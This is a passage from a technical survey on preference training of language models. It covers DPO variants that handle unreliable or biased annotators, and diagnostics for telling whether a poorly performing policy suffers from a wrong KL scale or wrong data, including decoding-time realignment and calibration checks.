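Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of η converge to the true values if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. That is a strong assumption, since the purpose of training is to learn those preferences. Their main datasets also did not identify annotators, so a single η covered all the labels. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The MultiPref dataset identifies its 227 annotators.

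| Data and model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The largest gain came from starting η at 0.9, while starting it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training, using pairs that several people have judged. For each annotator, their method, RGPO, estimates the probability of voting for the first response, the second or a tie, given each possible true answer. It then infers the most likely true answer for every pair, discards probable ties and multiplies the DPO loss by a weight:

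loss = −s · log σ(βΔ)

The weight s grows with agreement among reliable annotators. At the default setting it ranges only from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so contested pairs that pass the filter still get more than half the weight of unanimous ones. Lowering β on doubtful pairs can let their margins grow larger. Multiplying the loss by s avoids this problem, because a lower s always makes training on a pair stop at a smaller margin.

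On MultiPref with Llama-3-8B, RGPO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. It still reached 37.5% without the weights, but only 35.8% with the weights and no reliability estimates. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the labels and discarding ties, whose share rose from 12% to 29%. People may truly disagree on some of the discarded pairs. RGPO also improved most other results, with small losses on a few tests of Qwen2.5-7B.

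### A separate term for bias

Reliability weights can't remove a bias that all the annotators share. BA-DPO, from Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, instead adds a term for a feature that the developer names in advance, such as length:

loss = −log σ( βΔ + θ_k · (δ_w − δ_l) )

Here δ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is annotator k's bias toward the feature, which is learned during training. Suppose θ_k = 1 and the policy equals the reference. If the annotator picks the response with the feature, the bias explains much of the choice, and the pair's gradient on the policy is about half as large as in DPO. If the annotator picks the other response, the gradient is about 1.5 times as large as in DPO. Pairs that don't differ in the feature are treated as in DPO. The method assumes that annotators agree on everything except how much they favour the feature.

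The size of the shared bias can't be determined from the labels, because adding c to the reward for the feature and subtracting c from every θ_k leaves every predicted vote the same. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, if enough annotators have judged the same pairs, the labels determine the differences between their biases but not the average. If every annotator favours long answers by 1 in log-odds, that preference could reflect a real benefit of length, or it could be entirely bias.

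Moving c from the bias terms into the reward multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(c/β), which is about 22,000 when c = 1 and β = 0.1. A developer can keep the feature as common as it was under the reference policy, or set a target such as 50%. The first option is the default, and training starts with every θ_k at zero. In the experiments, the shared bias then went mostly into the bias terms rather than the policy, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

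The researchers tested the method on 60 simulated annotators and on real annotators from MultiPref. In the simulation, they signed responses with names that suggest a gender and a race, and gave the annotators an average bias of about 1 toward woman-coded and Black-coded names. For MultiPref, they treated length as the bias. The BA-DPO column is for a version with one bias term per feature, shared by all annotators.

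| Measure and model size | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded names, 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Woman-coded names, 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded names, 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Black-coded names, 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Answer length in tokens, 0.5 billion | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Answer length in tokens, 8 billion | 310 | 378 | 344 |

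Using a separate term for each annotator produced almost the same policies as treating all annotators alike. The policy has no information about who is judging, so only the annotators' average bias can affect it. Developers can therefore use the method without knowing which annotator made each judgment.

The results on length are harder to interpret because a longer answer is sometimes better. The AI judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model 6.5 after DPO and 6.1 after BA-DPO, but the judge's scores rose with length across the methods tested, so the drop could reflect the judge's bias. BA-DPO also leaves in place any bias the developer didn't name, and any the reference policy already had unless the developer sets a target.

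### Training for the worst case

RE-PO treats a label that the policy finds surprising as a likely mistake. Distributionally robust training does the opposite and gives surprising examples more weight, in case they come from a group that the data underrepresent. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, combine this approach with a check on where the responses came from. Their method, DoRA, is for datasets that mix responses people preferred with ones that language models wrote. Its loss is

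κ · log( average of exp(h · ℓ / κ) )

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example, such as the DPO loss on a pair. The paper calls the parameter κ λ, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The factor h is larger when an example's responses resemble a trusted set, according to small classifiers trained beforehand.

A small κ concentrates training on the examples with the highest losses, and a large κ brings it close to ordinary averaging. If h = 1 and two examples have losses of 0.5 and 2, the second counts 20 times as much as the first at κ = 0.5, 4.5 times at κ = 1 and 1.5 times at κ = 4. Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so a small κ risks concentrating training on them. The factor h is meant to keep them from dominating.

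This addresses a change of annotators only indirectly. The classifiers test whether responses resemble the trusted ones, regardless of who compared them, so the trusted set has to reflect what the users want. In the experiments, the trusted set consisted of the preferred responses in the original datasets, so it reflected the original annotators' tastes.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral-7B. Robust DPO, an earlier method for mislabelled pairs, did better with Mistral, reaching 77.8%. On UltraFeedback, DoRA lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of a version of DPO for ranked lists by half a point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from too many sources for the classifiers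 to work well.

The win rate on the dialogue data with Mistral-7B generally fell as κ rose from 0.5 to 4, so a stronger emphasis on hard examples improved performance within this range. Robust training without the classifiers gave less consistent results. It raised the win rate by one point or less for two methods that learn from lists of responses, but lowered it from 72.8% to 65.0% for a third, LIRE. For LIRE, the factor h alone raised the win rate to 80.8%, and combining h with robust training raised it to 84.0%.

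## Telling a scale error from a data error after training

When a model performs poorly after preference training, it may have moved too far or not far enough from the reference policy, or it may have moved toward the wrong responses. Changing β can fix the first problem, but the second requires different data, so it helps to identify the problem before starting another run.

### Order and distance

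In the ideal case, the trained policy's log-ratio, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], equals r(y)/λ_eff plus a constant shared by all responses to a prompt. A pure scale error changes only λ_eff, so the responses keep their order. Multiplying the log-ratios by a suitable number k then undoes the error:

π_k(y) = π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^k / Z

This policy is the optimum for a KL coefficient of λ_eff/k, so the right factor is k = λ_eff/λ. If training used DPO, this policy is also the optimum for a DPO coefficient of β/k.

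Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy makes them equally likely. The engineer wants λ = 0.5 and assumes b = 1, but the annotators' true sharpness is 2, so λ_eff is 0.25.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, λ = 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.27 |
| Trained, λ_eff = 0.25 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.66 |
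| Trained, log-ratios halved | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.27 |

Halving the log-ratios restores the intended policy exactly.

Suppose the scale is right but the annotators reverse the ranking of the first two responses, so the learned rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. The last column gives the average true reward, which is 0.79 under the intended policy.

| Factor k | First response | Second response | Third response | Average true reward |
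|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.56 |
| 1 (as trained) | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.29 |

With any positive factor, the second response stays ahead of the first and the average reward never exceeds 0.58. A negative factor reverses the whole ranking, so the worst response becomes the most common.

Some data errors preserve the order of the preference model's scores but can't be corrected by multiplying all the scores by one number. For example, when some labels are chosen at random, strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones, so no single factor restores both.

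A developer doesn't know the true rewards, so the test needs some trusted judgements, ideally from the people the model will serve. The developer first measures how often those people prefer the response with the higher log-ratio. This rate of agreement is the same for every positive k. The developer then varies k and measures quality on held-out tasks. If agreement is high and quality peaks away from k = 1, the scale is probably wrong. If agreement is low, the order is wrong. Varying k proves little on its own, because lowering k moves the model back toward the reference policy, which also limits the harm from bad labels. If training had learned the ranking exactly backwards, quality would keep rising as k fell from 1 to 0.

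### When the test can mislead

This test is an inference from the ideal case. The experiments below check whether rescaling imitates retraining, which is only part of it.

A preference model can rank responses in the wrong order even when the labels are correct, if it isn't flexible enough to fit every comparison and fits the most common ones at the expense of others. Clipping rewards also erases differences that rescaling can't restore, so a scale error made before clipping can look like a data error afterwards.

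If training is unfinished and each pair has a single, uncontradicted label, the stopping formula from Kruzhilov gives every pair the same margin, whether 55% or 99% of people would agree with the label. Rescaling can't recover differences in preference strength that the policy never learned.

When annotators disagree, a change in their sharpness alone can reverse the order, so a wrong order doesn't prove that anyone's tastes have changed.

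### Rescaling without retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced a way to apply the factor k while the model writes. Their method, DeRa, runs the reference and trained models side by side. At each step, both models produce logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. DeRa combines them before choosing a token:

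next-token probabilities = softmax( k · h_trained + (1 − k) · h_ref )

Setting k (λ in the paper) to 0 gives the reference policy, and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy. Running both models roughly doubles decoding time and memory. Averaging their weights avoids this overhead but gives worse results.

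The formula for π_k applies to whole responses, and DeRa approximates it one token at a time. Suppose every response has two tokens, and the reference policy gives each of four responses a probability of 25%. After training, the two that begin with A have probabilities of 49% and 1%, and the two that begin with B stay at 25% each. The trained policy still starts with A half the time, so DeRa does too, whatever the value of k. Under the exact formula, that share also depends on how good the endings are. At k = 0.5, the exact formula gives the best response a probability of 39%, and DeRa gives it 44%. At k = 2, the figures are 66% and 50%.

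Avoiding this approximation takes a lot of compute. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which raises a model's distribution over whole responses to a power, does so by repeatedly proposing new text and accepting or rejecting it. The approximation may often be harmless, though. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compared a token-by-token decoder with a whole-response correction on coding problems. Both produced usable code for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these, differed only in variable names or imports for 15, and had the same logic for the other 6. This is only indirect support for DeRa because that decoder targeted a different distribution.

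### How well rescaling imitates retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues tested DeRa on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with a KL coefficient of 0.1, used DeRa to imitate coefficients from 0.2 to 0.01, and trained separate models at those values for comparison. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even at coefficients well below 0.1. Both sets of results suggested that the original coefficient was too large. For a version trained with DPO, the DeRa results suggested that the coefficient was too small.

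The realigned and retrained models differed more on another measure, which was how often each model gave the summary that people preferred a higher average log-probability per token. The gap was small at small factors but grew as k rose, so diagnoses that rely on k above 1 are less reliable. The text itself also deteriorates at very high factors. In a task of rewriting arguments as prose, a factor of 2 reduced invented content, but a factor of 5 led the model to copy the arguments word for word and add gibberish.

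DeRa can also narrow the search for the right coefficient. Zephyr-7B, which its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scored about as well on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, at k = 0.5 as at k = 1. The researchers then retrained it at β = 0.2, the value that k = 0.5 approximates. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its mathematical ability.

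*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tried DeRa at k = 2 on four models trained with DPO. The table shows win rates on two AI-judged tests, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, k = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
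| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

The two larger models improved on both tests, which suggests that DPO hadn't moved them far enough. The evidence for the smaller models is mixed and may contain a mistake, because the paper gives them identical AlpacaEval figures. The comparison doesn't include models retrained at half the β, so it can't show whether the approximation or the greater distance hurt the smaller models.

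Later methods reduce the cost or extend the idea:

- Zhu and colleagues train the reference model to imitate the blended probabilities, so that only one model has to run. They blended a small reasoning model with a version that other developers had trained further. After 200 training steps at k = 1.5, the result solved 41.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 37.5% for the further-trained model. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem. At k = 10, the figure was 29.6%.
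- Their other method trains an extra copy of the network's bottom layer and blends the logits with and without it. Users can then adjust k within a single model, though it generates text more slowly.
- Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, apply the same formula to image generators. For factors between 0 and 1, the average error in an automatic preference score was about a quarter of the score's standard deviation. Factors above 1 could produce visible flaws.
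- *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the approximation during training. It estimates what slightly larger and smaller values of β would give, then adjusts β for each pair.

Blending logits doesn't always amount to rescaling. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) blends a specialist model with a separate safety model for the first few tokens, then lets the specialist continue alone. The two models don't share a reference policy, so changing the blend can't show whether β was right.

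### Checking predicted votes

A preference model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often each response wins the vote. For example, among pairs where it predicts a 70% chance that the first response wins, the first response should win about 70% of the time. The predicted probability is σ(βΔ) for a DPO policy and the sigmoid of the score difference for a reward model.

A calibration check can't reveal every scale error. DPO's optimum matches the annotators' votes at any β, so a fully trained policy is calibrated to its own annotators even if the engineer badly misjudged their sharpness. The check is more useful for detecting overfitting, or for finding responses and people that the training data don't represent.

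The usual measure is expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models, sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed win rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. It enters every pair twice, once in each order, because if the preferred response always came first, the observed win rate would be 100% in every bin.

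Calibration error doesn't separate scale from order, so the developer should also fit a slope a to the held-out votes:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(a · βΔ)

A slope of 1 means the scale matches the votes. At a slope of 0.5, a response predicted to win 73% of the votes wins only 62%. If one group of annotators has a slope of 0.5 but agrees with the policy's ranking about as often as its noisier votes allow, its members probably have the same tastes but vote less consistently. If the group's majority vote often contradicts the ranking, its members probably have different tastes.

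Measured calibration errors vary widely. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% for a baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B and 5.2% for its best model. The best model was also more accurate (90.9% versus 69.6%), so the improvement wasn't only in scale. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that calibration and accuracy correlate strongly but not perfectly across reward models, which is a reason to measure both.

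Some developers correct the scale before they measure it. *WildReward* (2026) fits a scale and an offset on half of a test set and reports an error below 3% on the other half. Because the fit removes most of any scale error, the low figure doesn't show that the raw scores had the right scale. In their study of careless annotators, Liu and colleagues applied a more flexible correction to open reward models, replacing each prediction with the win rate observed in its bin. On two datasets, the corrected predictions matched held-out votes better than the originals did.

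### Splitting the check by source and group

Checking calibration on pooled votes can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts that one response in a type of pair will get 70% of the vote, but it gets 90% from one group of annotators and 50% from an equally large group. The overall vote is 70%, so the model looks calibrated. Thies and colleagues make the same point about pooling, using weather forecasts and musical tastes as examples.

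A reward model's errors can depend on which model wrote the responses. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will turn out correct, overestimated this chance, especially when weaker models wrote the solutions. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models overvalue the responses of some language models compared with human votes in Chatbot Arena. A correction based on those votes also improved agreement for two models that weren't used to fit it. Such a bias can change the order of responses from different sources, so a single scale factor can't remove it.

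The subject of the prompt also matters. *DualEval* (2026), an evaluation method, compared two reward models' predictions with human choices, excluding ties. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
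| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The proprietary model's lead is about 17 points in coding and mathematics but only 6 in the miscellaneous category. A comparison of annotator groups should therefore use the same prompts, because the effect of prompt subject could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in the annotators' tastes.

None of these studies splits its results by annotator group. The reasons to do so come from the theory of disagreement and from evidence that annotators differ.

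### Fresh samples and new labels

Old comparisons show little about responses the policy has only recently learned to write. Three checks use new data.

The first check measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The developer estimates the KL divergence between the two on fresh samples, as in a sweep, because DPO losses aren't comparable across values of β. A large divergence doesn't show whether the policy moved in the right direction.

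The second check compares margins with votes on pairs that many people have judged. At β = 0.1, the odds rule predicts a margin of 11 for a 75% vote and 22 for a 90% vote. Measured margins of 5.5 and 11 would suggest that the policy's margins are in the right proportion but that it moved half as far as it should have. A margin of 11 for both would suggest that it learned which response people prefer but not how strongly. The check needs many labels per pair. Even with 100, the predicted margin for a 75% vote has a standard error of about 2.3.

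For the third, the policy writes two responses to each of several hundred new prompts, and people similar to the intended users pick the one they prefer. The developer checks how often the log-ratio favours the response they picked. If people split 70–30 on every pair, even a perfect ranking matches only 70% of single votes, and two annotators agree only 58% of the time. The developer therefore has several people judge some of the pairs to find out how much agreement is possible. If the log-ratio matches people's choices at close to that limit on old pairs but at close to chance on the new ones, the training data probably don't cover what the policy now writes.

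### From symptom to remedy

In the table, "agreement" means how often the policy's log-ratio is higher for the response that trusted judges prefer, relative to the limit set by the judges' own disagreement.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement is high, and quality peaks at k below 1 | The policy moved too far | Retrain once at β/k | Keep the larger β, or decode with DeRa |
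| Agreement is high, and quality peaks at k above 1 | β is too large, or training stopped early | Continue training at the same β and see whether margins grow | Train longer if they do; otherwise lower β |
| Strong and weak preferences have similar margins | Training stopped early, or each pair has only one label | Compare margins with votes on pairs that many people have judged | Collect repeated labels and train longer |
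| One annotator group has a different slope but similar agreement | The group differs in sharpness | Compare log-odds between groups on the same pairs | Change β in proportion to sharpness when training on that group's labels |
| Agreement is low for one annotator group | The group has different tastes, or its labels are careless | Ask the same people again | If they are consistent, decide whose preferences should count and collect labels from those people; otherwise improve the labelling |
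| Agreement is low for one source of responses | The judge is biased, or the data cover that source poorly | Compare predicted and human win rates between sources | Correct the judge or add comparisons with that source |
| Agreement is high on old pairs and low on fresh ones | The policy has moved beyond its data | Measure KL and label more fresh pairs | Train on fresh responses, with a larger β until the data improve |
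| Agreement is low even on the training pairs, though the labels are sound | The network can't fit all the pairs, or some kinds of pair dominate | Count each kind of comparison and reweight them in a small run | Rebalance the pairs or train more of the network |
| DeRa and a retrained model give different results | The token-by-token approximation is poor, or the training runs differ in more than β | Repeat the comparison at a factor closer to 1 | Rely on the retrained model |
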